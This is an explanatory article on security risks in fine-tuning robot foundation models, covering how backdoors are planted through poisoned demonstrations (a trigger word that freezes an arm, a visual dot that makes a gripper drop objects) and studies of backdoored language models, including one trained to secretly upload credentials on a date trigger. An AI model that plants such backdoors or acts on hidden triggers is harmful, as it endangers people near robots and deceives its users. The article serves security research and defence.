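# Security of fine-tuning pipelines for pretrained robot foundation models

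## How robot foundation models are built and fine-tuned

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that controls a robot and can be adapted by other people to their own machines. Most of these networks are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images, a written instruction and often the robot's joint positions into robot movements. Developers start from networks that already process images and text, train them on a large collection of recorded robot demonstrations, and publish the result as a base model. A laboratory or company then fine-tunes the base model by training it further on a much smaller set of demonstrations of its own tasks, usually recorded on its own robot.

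Few users control this whole chain. The base model comes from one organisation, many of the demonstrations come from others, and the training may run on a rented computer. Anyone who tampers with the data or the weights at any stage can try to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. The trigger may be an object on the table, a word in the instruction or a position of the arm. Without it the robot works normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. What an attacker can achieve depends on how a VLA computes a movement and on which of its weights change in training.

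### From a camera image to a movement

OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion weights, is a convenient example because its structure is simple. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and other institutions introduced it in *OpenVLA* (2024). Suppose a camera looks at a table and the instruction is "put the carrot in the bowl". The 224-by-224-pixel image first goes to the vision encoder, the pretrained part that turns an image into a list of feature vectors. OpenVLA uses two encoders side by side. SigLIP's features mostly represent what the objects are, and DINOv2's add finer spatial detail. The model joins their features patch by patch, producing 256 vectors per camera view.

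A small two-layer network, the projector, converts each vector into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model, Llama 2, is the backbone. It takes in the image vectors and the words of the instruction as a single sequence and combines them. From this point on, a patch of the image and a word have the same form inside the network, so either can in principle serve as a trigger. The action head turns the backbone's output into seven numbers: three for the displacement of the robot's hand, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write the computation as nested functions, which in words come to

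movement = head( backbone( projector( encoder(image) ), instruction ) )

The robot carries out the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats about six times a second on a fast desktop graphics card. OpenVLA receives one image at a time and no history, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes, so each movement depends only on the current view. A visual trigger therefore affects such a model only while the trigger is visible to the camera, although an arm that has already moved off course may not recover.

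### Three ways of producing the action

A language model picks its next word from a fixed vocabulary, so OpenVLA represents movements as entries in that vocabulary. For each of the seven numbers, it divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins. In an invented example, forward motion between those percentiles runs from −2.00 cm to +3.12 cm per step. The range is 5.12 cm, so each bin is 0.02 cm wide. A forward movement of 1.047 cm is 3.047 cm above the lower end. Dividing by 0.02 gives 152.35, so the movement falls into bin 152, counting from zero. Decoding returns the middle of that bin, 1.05 cm, for a rounding error of 0.003 cm. Using percentiles keeps a few extreme recordings from making every bin wider. The 256 bin numbers replace the 256 least-used entries in Llama 2's vocabulary, and the backbone outputs seven of them in a row for each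 step.

Generating action tokens one at a time is slow. OpenVLA takes a third of a second per step on an A100, a data-centre processor, but many two-armed robots need 25 to 50 commands a second. Generating tokens this way also makes action chunks impractical. These are short sequences of future movements that a model predicts at once and the robot carries out before querying the model again. A chunk of eight movements would need 56 passes through the backbone.

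Direct regression avoids the vocabulary. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) replaced OpenVLA's output layer with a small network that returns the movement as ordinary numbers, and trained it to minimise the absolute difference between predicted and recorded values. They also changed the backbone so that it produces all 56 numbers of a chunk in one pass. On LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks, average success rose from 76.5% to 97.1%, and the model produced actions 26 times as fast. These gains came from several changes, not regression alone. When they replaced regression with a diffusion model, which removes noise from a random guess step by step, success was about the same, but each chunk needed 50 passes.

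Regression gives one answer per situation. If half of the demonstrators reach round a cup on the left and half on the right, a single answer cannot represent both habits. Flow matching can. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, built a model of that name in which a separate "action expert" of 300 million weights works alongside a three-billion-weight vision-language model. It starts from random numbers and shifts them, in small steps, until they form a plausible chunk of movements. For training, take a recorded chunk A, some random noise ε and a number τ between 0 and 1, and blend them into X = τA + (1 − τ)ε. The network receives X and the observation o (images, instruction and joint angles) and outputs a direction v. The loss is

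loss = average of ‖ v(X, o) − (A − ε) ‖²

so the network learns to point from the noise towards the recorded action. (Black and colleagues print the target as ε − A, but their rule for generating actions adds v at each step and needs the sign given here.) At run time π0 takes ten steps. If the recorded value is 0.4 and the random start is −0.6, the correct direction is 1.0, and ten steps of a tenth each lead from −0.6 to 0.4. Another random start can end in another movement, which is how the model can keep both ways round the cup.

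π0 predicts 50 movements at once and can drive a robot at up to 50 commands a second. The price is the repeated running of the action expert, and developers are still trying to bring it down: *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes a model that starts from the movements the robot has just made instead of from noise. Some developers now combine the methods. Meituan's robot model, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), went through pretraining with discrete action tokens and then switched to flow matching for continuous control.

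The length of the chunk matters as much for security as how the model computes it. Kim and colleagues let the robot finish all eight movements before querying the model again. In this setup, a trigger object that is in view during a query can control the whole chunk, even if someone removes it a moment later.

### What the training rewards

All three methods rest on behaviour cloning, the imitation of recorded demonstrations. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of attacks and defences, give the objective in a form equivalent to

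L(θ) = −𝔼 [ Σₜ log p(aₜ | o₁ … oₜ, ℓ; θ) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, aₜ for the action recorded at time t, o₁ … oₜ for the observations up to then, and ℓ for the instruction. The sum runs over the steps of one demonstration, and 𝔼 is the average over the dataset. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability that the model gives to the demonstrator's action at each recorded step. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so training corrects the model most strongly where it gives the recorded action a low probability. OpenVLA uses this loss on its action tokens. Regression and flow matching replace the log-probability with a distance, but they still treat the recorded action as correct.

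The loss has no term for safety, or even for completing the task. If some recordings show the arm dropping its load whenever a certain object is on the table, the model lowers its loss by learning to drop the load in those scenes. It learns a backdoor planted in the data the same way it learns any other behavior, so the training curve may look normal.

Repetition may also help the attacker. Large language models usually pass over their training data once or twice, but OpenVLA's developers made 27 passes because performance on real robots kept improving until the model predicted more than 95% of the training action tokens correctly. The model would therefore train on a tampered episode 27 times. It would train on the honest episodes just as often, so experiments are needed to determine whether repetition gives the attacker a net advantage.

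### Which weights change in fine-tuning

A user with a base model and a few dozen demonstrations has to decide how much of the network to train. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA, a common type of adapter, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. For each weight matrix W it adapts, it trains two thin matrices, and the layer computes with the sum of W and their product. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, a rank-32 adapter has 262,144, or 1.6% as many. A third option is to freeze the vision encoder and train the rest.

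The OpenVLA team compared these choices, and two cheaper ones, on table-top tasks with a real Franka arm:

| Part trained | Weights trained (millions) | GPU memory | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 7,188 | 163 GB | 69.7% |
| Adapter, rank 32 | 98 | 60 GB | 68.2% |
| Vision encoder, token embeddings and last layer | 914 | 64 GB | 62.1% |
| Everything except the vision encoder | 6,760 | 156 GB | 47.0% |
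| Token embeddings and last layer only | 465 | 51 GB | 30.3% |

Each figure comes from 33 rollouts (attempts at a task by the trained model) and has a standard error of six to eight points. The team also ran this comparison on a slightly smaller version of OpenVLA with SigLIP alone. The difference between full fine-tuning and the adapter could easily be due to chance. The difference between full fine-tuning and the frozen encoder is a little over twice its standard error, which is suggestive and agrees with the team's earlier finding in pretraining.

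As the table shows, adapters need less hardware than full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning used eight A100 GPUs for 5 to 15 hours per task, while the adapter used one for 10 to 15 hours. Users with enough hardware choose full fine-tuning when they want every part of the model to adjust to an unfamiliar robot or camera. Freezing the encoder preserves the features it learned from an enormous number of internet images, which training on a small robot dataset can degrade.

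How often developers freeze the encoder is less clear. Li and colleagues write that robot developers typically freeze it or tune it only lightly, while the OpenVLA team found tuning it crucial. Differences in pretraining may explain the disagreement. DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026) reports on a VLA that has no separate vision encoder and instead passes pixels through one light layer into the backbone. It reached 90.9% on LIBERO with the backbone frozen and 95.3% after full fine-tuning. A frozen backbone from the Qwen3-VL family reached only 79.5%. Freezing can therefore reduce performance slightly or substantially, depending on what the frozen part already represents.

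In the same experiments, the model fine-tuned on robot actions alone lost its ability to understand and produce text, and it succeeded in only 10.7% of tasks in unfamiliar simulated scenes. Mixing in data for general image and language understanding raised the success rate to 69.4%. This also adds another dataset, from another supplier, to the pipeline.

If a user downloads a tampered base model, the fine-tuning method determines which of its weights can change. A frozen encoder stays exactly as its supplier left it. An adapter keeps all the original weights and adds a learned correction. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but training creates no pressure to change weights that don't affect the model's output on the demonstrations. How much of the tampering survives depends on how much each module's weights actually change.

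### Base models in use in late 2026

Many users meet these models through LeRobot, an open-source robot learning library from Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing AI models and datasets. LeRobot lists more than a dozen supported VLAs, including π0 and its successor π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, SmolVLA, EO-1, MolmoAct2 from the Allen Institute for AI, and EVO1. Several are small. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) reports that EVO1 has 0.77 billion weights and that GR00T N1.7 combines a two-billion-weight vision-language model with a flow-matching action head. Adapter training for MolmoAct2 needs only one 24 GB graphics card. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) finds that most current backbones have between two and four billion weights.

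Companies continue to release new base models. Xiaomi openly released Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in August, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). A newer family of models predicts future video together with the actions. The largest recent example is Praxis-1, which has 27 billion freely downloadable weights. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports that it completed 46.2% of 1,200 episodes on a simulated benchmark, more than any open-weight VLA.

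OpenVLA is not on LeRobot's list, yet much of the security research started with it. *BadVLA* (2025), an early backdoor attack on VLAs, used four variants of OpenVLA and one other model. The original OpenVLA uses discrete tokens and one camera, and takes no joint positions as input. Researchers have to test whether a result on it carries over to a flow-matching model that takes three camera views and joint angles as input.

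### Where the demonstrations come from

Most fine-tuning data comes from teleoperation. In a common low-cost setup, a person moves a leader arm by hand, a follower arm copies it, and software records the demonstration. Each recorded demonstration, called an episode, contains camera video, the robot's joint states, the actions and an instruction such as "grasp the block". Before training, the software uses statistics of the dataset to rescale each action dimension, typically to the range from −1 to +1. The same statistics are used to convert the model's outputs back into physical movements. Whoever supplies the data therefore also determines the scale, but tampering with it would be a poor way to hide a backdoor because it would distort every movement and a user would probably notice.

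The instruction doesn't have to come from the person who moved the arm. LeRobot's format can now hold timestamped subtasks, plans and corrections, and a vision-language model can generate them from the video. This saves a lot of tedious work, but an error or manipulation in the labelling model would pass into the training text of every episode it labels.

Software can also generate demonstrations. Sahoo, Huang and Silver (2026), in *DATAFARM*, fine-tuned a version of π0.5 on three table-top tasks, where its average success rate had been 1.7%. Demonstrations from human teleoperation raised this to 61.7%. Demonstrations from a motion-planning program raised it only to 8.3%, although all of them solved the task. When the planner imitated the postures, style and timing of the model's pretraining data, the success rate rose to 56.7%. How the robot moves in a demonstration evidently matters a good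 deal, and checking that each episode ends in success reveals little about what the episode will teach the model.

Pretraining needs far more data than one laboratory can record, so developers pool it. Open X-Embodiment, the best-known collection, had more than 70 datasets with over two million recordings by the time OpenVLA was released. OpenVLA used 970,000 of these recordings. It kept only datasets with a single arm and at least one external camera, gave less weight to those with little variety, and removed some empty actions. These are sensible filters for quality and format, but none is designed to detect deliberate tampering, and a careful attacker's recordings would pass them all. Companies also add their own data. For example, NVIDIA pretrained GR00T N1.7 on about 32,000 hours of robot demonstrations and first-person human video, plus 8,000 hours of simulation.

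Besides the big collections, thousands of people now upload recordings from their own robots. *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* (杨, 2026), a news summary of the company's autumn figures, reports that robot recordings have become the second most popular type of dataset on Hugging Face, after text generation, and that their number grew fifteenfold in a year. The two most popular robot datasets each had more than 900,000 downloads in 30 days. Developers can also train several models on one dataset. *Running Next-Generation LeRobot Policies using lerobot-robot-ros2-zenoh SDK* describes using the same teleoperation data to compare four base models on one arm. If someone had tampered with that data, all four models would have trained on it.

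### Who controls each stage

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 96 papers on the security and privacy of such robots, sort each risk by the place where it enters and not by the place where the harm shows. A tampered model file counts as a problem of the model even if the result is a broken arm. The same approach works for the fine-tuning pipeline:

| Stage | Who controls it | What they could alter |
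|---|---|---|
| Recording | Operators of the leader arm, contractors, the laboratory | Movements, objects in view, instructions |
| Sharing | Uploaders, curators of pooled collections, the hosting site | Episodes, labels, statistics, the version a user receives |
| Synthetic data | Makers and operators of simulators, planners and world models (which generate camera views) | Generated images, movements and labels |
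| Training service | The company or person running the training job | Data, loss function, training procedure, the weights handed back |
| Released weights | Publishers of base models and adapters, the hosting site | Any weight, and the code and settings that accompany the file |
| Deployment | The robot's owner, and people who can enter the scene or give instructions | Objects, instructions, surrounding software; they can also present a trigger |

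The attackers in the table have very different powers. A volunteer who uploads 50 episodes can influence a model only through those examples, and everyone else's data limits their effect. A training provider can also change the training objective. *BadVLA* assumes an attacker of this second kind, who can add samples, change the loss and steer the optimisation, but cannot change the model's architecture or touch the robot after delivery.

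One organisation may also control several stages. With one added option, LeRobot's training command uploads a user's dataset to Hugging Face, trains the model there and stores the result on the same site. NVIDIA offers a base model, simulators and an open robot dataset that has been downloaded more than 15 million times, and The Information's *Hugging Face Is Making A Big Robotics Push* describes NVIDIA as the buyer of Hugging Face. A single break-in at such an organisation could affect more of the pipeline, though tampering is not necessarily more likely, since a large company has much to lose and can afford good security.

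Fine-tuning can continue after deployment. LeRobot has a mode in which a person watches the robot, takes over with the leader arm when something goes wrong, and saves the correction for the next round of fine-tuning. Another mode records continuously and uploads the recordings as it runs. A person with access to a working robot can therefore supply training data.

### Tampered models and adversarial images

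Some attacks on VLAs exploit weaknesses that are present even when nobody has tampered with the training. Lu and colleagues computed a printed patch that disturbs a VLA when it appears in the camera image. They needed full access to one model to optimise the patch, which then also worked on models they had not used. The attacked models all had the weights their developers released.

An attacker puts a backdoor in a model's weights by training the model to associate a trigger with a behaviour. The trigger can be an ordinary object such as a mug, which an adversarial patch cannot be, because an untampered copy of the model would treat the mug like any other object. Replacing the weights with a clean copy removes a backdoor but leaves the model just as vulnerable to adversarial patches, which screening the training data cannot stop either. Li and colleagues divide their survey the same way,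 into attacks at training time and attacks at inference time, when the finished model runs.

### Measuring whether an attack works

The basic measure is the success rate, the share of rollouts in which the robot completes the instructed task. Researchers mostly measure it in simulation, where rollouts are easy to run and everyone can use the same scenes. LIBERO simulates a Franka arm at a table. Experiments usually use four of its suites, which vary the layout, the objects, the goal or the length of the task. Each suite has ten tasks and 500 demonstrations. LIBERO-plus, which LeRobot also supports, adds about 10,000 altered versions with different lighting, camera angles or instruction wording. Another simulator, SimplerEnv, includes tasks such as picking up a drink can with a Google robot. High scores in either simulator do not guarantee that a backdoor trigger works in front of a real camera.

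For backdoors the usual figure is the attack success rate (ASR), and papers define it in different ways. *BadVLA* uses a formula that measures task failure:

ASR = min( 1, (1 − SR with trigger ∕ baseline with trigger) × (SR clean ∕ baseline clean) )

SR is the success rate of the attacked model, "clean" means that no trigger is present, and the baseline is the same model without the attack. In a hypothetical example, the baseline completes 96% of clean tasks and 95% with the trigger object on the table, while the attacked model completes 94% of clean tasks and 19% with the trigger present. The first factor is 1 − 19/95 = 0.80 and the second is 94/96 ≈ 0.98, so the ASR is about 0.78, or 78%.

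The formula includes the baseline model's performance with the trigger present because a strange object can distract even an unattacked model, and those failures shouldn't count as the attack's success. The second factor lowers the score of an attack that damages normal performance, and a model that fails at everything scores zero. In one of *BadVLA*'s tests, the robot failed every time the trigger was present, but its clean success rate had fallen from 80% to 70%, so the ASR was 87.5%. The cap at 1 is necessary because an attacked model sometimes does slightly better than the baseline on clean tasks.

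The formula counts all task failures equally, whether the arm freezes, moves off course or hits the table. Targeted attacks aim for one particular action, so their ASR measures how often that action occurs. If the robot performs the attacker's chosen action in 60 of 100 rollouts with the trigger, fails in some other way in 25 and completes the task in 15, the targeted ASR is 60%. The task-failure formula, with the other figures as before, gives 82%.

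## A few poisoned recordings in a shared dataset

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) tested how much damage a volunteer could do this way by uploading recordings to a public robot dataset. On their robot, three poisoned recordings among 320 honest ones were enough to stop the arm from working whenever a chosen word appeared in the instruction.

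### The robot and the task

The robot was an SO-101, a 3D-printable arm with six joints and parts that cost about €225 (Cadene, Alibert and colleagues, 2026, *LeRobot*). One camera looked down from about 60 cm above the table, and another was mounted on the wrist. The arm had to pick up a blue Lego brick from a random position and place it on a black square. An experienced operator recorded 400 demonstrations of 15 seconds each. Bühler and Schutera used 320 for training and held back 80.

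The model was SmolVLA, a VLA with 450 million weights that runs on consumer hardware and generates movements by flow matching. It is an obvious model to test because Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025), in *SmolVLA*, pretrained it entirely on recordings that volunteers shared. Bühler and Schutera fine-tuned the public base model on the clean episodes for 100,000 steps, then trained three separate models from the result for another 40,000 steps each. The first received only the 320 clean episodes, the second also received one poisoned episode, and the third also received three poisoned episodes.

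Each model then attempted the task 120 times on the real arm, for a total of 360 evaluation episodes. The instruction had three wordings, and each wording had four versions, one without the trigger word and three with it at the front, in the middle or at the end. Each model made ten attempts at each version. An attempt succeeded if the brick was on the square within 30 seconds.

### How a word can stop the arm

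In the poisoned episodes, the instruction contained an invented word and the recorded action was the same fixed pose at every step. The model learns through behaviour cloning to predict that pose when the word is present, while the clean episodes keep it predicting normal movements otherwise. The camera images came from ordinary recordings, so the word is the most reliable way to tell the two kinds of episode apart.

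No clean episode contains the word, so the model doesn't learn from them to keep working when it appears. This is probably why so few poisoned episodes can be enough. Clean training can still weaken the association indirectly, because clean and poisoned examples adjust the same weights.

The attacker doesn't need a robot, because they can alter existing recordings. They do need to control both the actions and the text of a few episodes, and someone must later include the trigger word in an instruction.

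### Results on the real arm

| Poisoned episodes added | Success, ordinary instruction | Success with trigger word | Trajectory score with trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% | about 0.94 |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% | 0.94 |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% | 0.17 |

Each success rate with the trigger word is an average over the word's three positions in the instruction, based on 90 attempts in total. With one poisoned episode in the training data, the robot succeeded in 6 of 90 attempts. With three, all 90 failed and the arm locked into a fixed pose. The training data had the word only at the front of the instruction, but it also worked in the middle and at the end.

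The 50% success rate without any trigger is low. Bühler and Schutera attribute it to the random brick positions, the time limit, a small computing budget and cameras that shifted slightly. It is broadly in line with other results. On a similar Lego task, Shukor and colleagues reported 90% for familiar brick positions and 50% for new ones, with partial credit for a successful grasp.

Bühler and Schutera conclude that the poisoning did not affect normal behaviour. Their data rule out a large effect but not a moderate one. Each clean success rate comes from only 30 attempts and has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so they could easily have missed a ten-point drop. An owner would also struggle to notice a drop of that size in a robot that already fails half the time.

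### What the trajectory error adds

A success rate cannot distinguish an arm that barely misses the brick from one that never reaches for it. Bühler and Schutera therefore also ran the models on the 80 held-out recordings and measured the average difference between the predicted and the recorded joint angles. They rescaled this error across all conditions:

score = 1 − (error − smallest error) ∕ (largest error − smallest error)

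The best condition scores 1 and the worst scores 0. For example, if errors ranged from 4 to 34 degrees, an error of 29 degrees would score 0.17 and an error of 5.8 degrees would score 0.94.

With three poisoned episodes the score fell to 0.17, which fits a model that has learned to output the attacker's pose. With one, it stayed at 0.94, the same as for ordinary instructions. One episode therefore did not teach the model the behaviour it contained. The arm still moved roughly as it should, but it no longer completed the task reliably. The score can be high even when the arm fails because a small error can be enough to miss a Lego brick. The held-out recordings also supply the correct camera image at every step, whereas on the real arm each error affects the next camera images.

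The score also qualifies the finding about the word's position. After three poisoned episodes, the score was 0.05 with the word at the front, 0.18 in the middle and 0.27 at the end. The backdoor was strongest where the training data had placed the word, a difference not visible in the success rates because they were zero in every position.

### How much of the effect is poisoning?

The model trained without poisoned episodes had never seen the trigger word, but its success rate still fell from about 50% to 27.8% when the word appeared. With one poisoned episode, the rate fell to 6.7%, so roughly half of the total drop of about 43 points comes from ordinary fragility to an unfamiliar word. *BadVLA*'s formula, which accounts for this fragility, gives an attack success rate of 76% for one poisoned episode, while comparing with the clean success rate alone would give 87%. Both methods give 100%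 for three poisoned episodes.

SmolVLA is known to be sensitive to wording. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark that appends irrelevant camera and scene parameters to its instructions. Removing this text raised SmolVLA's success by 18 to 41 points, depending on the suite, and raised it even more for a version fine-tuned on the benchmark. The other eight models changed by at most 8.2 points. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026), SmolVLA's success fell from 71% to 12% when the instruction named the object differently and the object was heavier. Most of the drop came from the wording, since the extra weight lowered success by at most eight points. π0.5 stayed within five points of its normal result under every wording.

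The one-episode result looks a lot like this fragility, since in both cases the predicted movements stay close to normal while the task fails. The poisoned episode probably made performance worse, because chance variation among the attempts is unlikely to explain the difference between 25 and 6 successes in 90 attempts. But it may only have amplified an existing weakness.

A useful control would have been to give the poisoned models a different invented word. If they also froze on that word, they would have learned to stop at any unfamiliar instruction, and the user would discover the problem much sooner. Without this control, even the three-episode result does not show that the backdoor responds to one particular word.

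The experiment covers one word, one task and one robot, a limit Bühler and Schutera acknowledge. Other models may respond less to text. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that an empty instruction reduced SmolVLA's success rate from 89.2% to zero on LIBERO's object suite, while a fine-tuned variant of OpenVLA still succeeded in 96% of attempts. A trigger word has less effect on a model that can ignore the instruction, and DropVLA, an attack that forces a chosen action, had weak results with text triggers. Even SmolVLA does not always depend on the text, since a version trained for another simulator kept an 82% success rate on easy tasks with no instruction.

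### Share or number

Three poisoned episodes in 323 are about 1% of the training data. Bühler and Schutera apply this share to the LeRobot community collection that Shukor and colleagues used for pretraining. It contains about 22,900 episodes and 10.6 million video frames from 481 datasets, so an attacker would have to contribute about 230 poisoned episodes. If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned episodes rather than their share, a handful might be enough, however large the collection becomes.

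| Recordings | Episodes | 1% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera's clean training set | 320 | 3 |
| SmolVLA's pretraining collection | 22,900 | 229 |
| A newer community collection | 50,622 | 506 |
| Shared SO-100 and SO-101 recordings | 136,809 | 1,368 |

The third row comes from Hugging Face's *Lerobot Community Datasets v3*, which pools 791 datasets from 235 contributors. The last row adds up Cadene and colleagues' counts for the SO-101 and its predecessor.

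One person could record even the larger numbers of episodes. Datasets in the newer collection contain 64 episodes on average, and the most active contributor supplied 57 datasets. If those are of average size, this person recorded about 3,600 episodes, seven times the 1% share. Whether the attack depends on the share or the number of poisoned episodes therefore matters more for how easy the attack is and how hard it is to detect than for whether anyone could carry it out.

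Bühler and Schutera trained all three of their models on the same 320 clean episodes, so adding poisoned episodes raised both their number and their share of the dataset. Their results therefore cannot separate the effects of the two. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) has the same limitation, because its experiment varied only the poisoned share within a dataset. In its simulated driving task, poisoning 2.31% of the dataset allowed an attacker to take nearly complete control with a small visual patch.

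The evidence is much better for language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained with 250 of these documents, but none did with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest models.

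The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is closer to the robot experiment. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Here the attack success rate is the share of triggered requests that the model obeyed. For k poisoned examples in a dataset of n examples, they fitted the equation

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−q), where q = 0.86^k

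Since q shrinks quickly as k grows, the size of the dataset soon makes little difference. By the equation, reaching an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. If the attack instead required a fixed share of the dataset, the larger one would need a hundred times as many. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data can produce a different equation, so its exact form deserves little weight, but the experiments themselves also show the weak dependence on n.

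The required number of poisoned examples varies between attacks. Souly and colleagues found that it rose from 20 to 90 in one setting when they lowered the learning rate. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to secretly upload a user's credentials once the date reached a chosen year. Across 161 training runs, they also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000.

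Near that threshold, four runs with the same data and almost the same final loss had attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%, depending on the random seed. Bühler and Schutera trained one model per dataset, so repeating their run with a single poisoned episode could give a quite different result.

### Why the result may not carry over to robots

The argument for a constant number of poisoned examples also applies to robot datasets. Clean recordings rarely contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to contradict the poisoned ones. Like language models, SmolVLA learns from examples by gradient descent, and moving to a fixed pose is about as simple as producing gibberish. A more complicated behaviour may need more poisoned examples, as the credential theft did.

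Poisoned episodes are harder to count than poisoned documents, however, because each frame of an episode can serve as a training example. An average episode in SmolVLA's pretraining collection has about 460 frames. Pretraining ran for 200,000 steps with 256 frames per step, or almost five passes over the collection. Frames from three poisoned episodes of average length would have appeared about 6,700 times in total. In fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues showed each example only once. So three poisoned episodes are not obviously less training data than 250 poisoned documents, although the frames of a poisoned episode can be nearly identical and probably teach the model less than separate examples would.

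The clean data also differ. Bühler and Schutera's recordings all show one task on one arm, so an unfamiliar word stands out, whereas a community collection contains many tasks, camera positions and careless labels, and honest contributors use rare words too. In such varied data, a backdoor learned from a few episodes on one table might work only in similar scenes. The trained part of the network is also much smaller. Shukor and colleagues froze SmolVLA's vision-language model and trained only the action expert, which has about 100 million weights, while the smallest model that Souly and colleagues pretrained had 600 million.

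The projection to 230 episodes also places the poison earlier in the pipeline. Bühler and Schutera added it in the last round of training before they tested the robot, whereas poison in a pretraining collection would come before the user's own fine-tuning on clean demonstrations. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the beginning of fine-tuning, enough clean training afterwards reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. Bühler and Schutera's experiment is therefore better evidence about a user who downloads a shared dataset for the final fine-tuning than about the developer of a base model.

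To settle the question for robots, someone would have to keep the number of poisoned episodes fixed while increasing the clean data from hundreds to tens of thousands of episodes, with several training runs at each size.

Existing data cleaning might stop this particular attack by accident. Many labels in the community recordings were vague or missing, so Shukor and colleagues used a vision-language model to write a short new instruction for each dataset. The model was given the original label and could have copied an invented word from it, but it was prompted to be concise and would probably have left the word out. The poisoned movements would then remain in the data without their trigger. This relabeling doesn't protect someone who fine-tunes directly on a downloaded dataset. Hugging Face's cleaning of the newer collection dealt with missing videos and incompatible file formats, and a poisoned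 episode need not have either problem. Dataset auditing could look for a rare word in the instruction and an arm whose recorded commands never change, since this attack leaves both in the data.

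## Demonstrations altered to force an action or change the goal

Bühler and Schutera's three poisoned recordings made an arm stop. Other researchers have altered demonstrations to make a robot do something the attacker chose, such as letting go of an object or performing a task other than the one instructed. These targeted attacks can be more dangerous, because a robot that drops a pan of hot oil does more harm than one that stands still. They also need stricter tests, because a failed task does not show that the attacker controls the arm.

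### Forcing the gripper open

*TabVLA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, later renamed DropVLA, that makes a robot open its gripper while carrying an object. The attacker can alter a few training episodes but knows nothing about the model's architecture or weights. Xu and colleagues tested the attack on OpenVLA-OFT, Kim and colleagues' version of OpenVLA, which predicts eight movements at a time by regression. They fine-tuned the model on 432 episodes from LIBERO's spatial suite and repeated each training run with three random seeds.

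A poisoned episode is a genuine recording with two changes. A trigger appears in the camera image, the instruction or both, and the gripper command is "open" where the demonstrator kept the gripper closed. Altering only a few isolated steps did not work because action chunks overlap.

Suppose only step 40 of an episode is labeled "open". With chunks of eight commands, step 40 is in the eight chunks that start at steps 33 to 40. Each contains one "open" and seven "closed" commands, with the "open" in a different position each time. For seven of the eight chunks, the model sees an image from before step 40, when the trigger may not be visible yet. Many unaltered episodes have similar images and only "closed" commands. Regression on absolute differences predicts the median of conflicting labels, so a few "open" commands barely change the prediction.

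The conflict nearly disappears if every step of the carrying phase has the same label. If that phase lasts 60 steps, 53 of the 60 chunks that start in it also end in it, and all eight commands in each are "open". The other seven run past the end of the phase, where the command is "open" anyway because the demonstrator has released the object. Conflicts remain only in the few chunks that start just before the grasp.

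The same consistency leaves evidence in the data. For dozens of steps, the command is "open" while the video shows the gripper holding the object. A program that compares gripper commands with the gripper's recorded positions could detect this mismatch, unless the attacker has also altered those positions.

Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds of the trigger's appearance. With a small dot in the camera image as the trigger, the attack succeeded in 98.67% of tests when they poisoned 0.31% of the episodes (one episode in this small dataset), 99.83% at 1.25% and 99.67% at 5%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models still completed 98.5% to 99.2% of their tasks. An unpoisoned model dropped the object in 3% to 4% of the same tests, so accidental drops explain very little of the result.

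The average response took 7 to 9 milliseconds of simulated time, which excludes the model's computing time because the simulator pauses while the model computes. A real robot's response would include that computing time, and the robot might first finish the chunk of actions it had already started.

Xu and colleagues treat the trigger, a dot, as a stand-in for a sticker or a light that someone places in the scene, but software drew it at the same position in every image. Its size, shape and transparency hardly mattered, but moving it to the centre of the image cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 0.5%. A real sticker changes position in the image whenever the camera or the object it is on moves. The success rates near 99% therefore apply to an attacker who can edit the camera feed, and are much weaker evidence for what an attacker could do by only placing something in the scene.

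*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on VLAs, tested a poisoning attack on a real Franka arm running π0-fast, a version of π0 that outputs discrete action tokens. Its authors include Xu, Zheng and two of their co-authors. The trigger was a coloured cube, and 4% of the data was poisoned. The attack worked in 20% of 200 trials, compared with 94% for the same model in simulation with the dot as the trigger. The trigger, camera and robot all differed between the two tests, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

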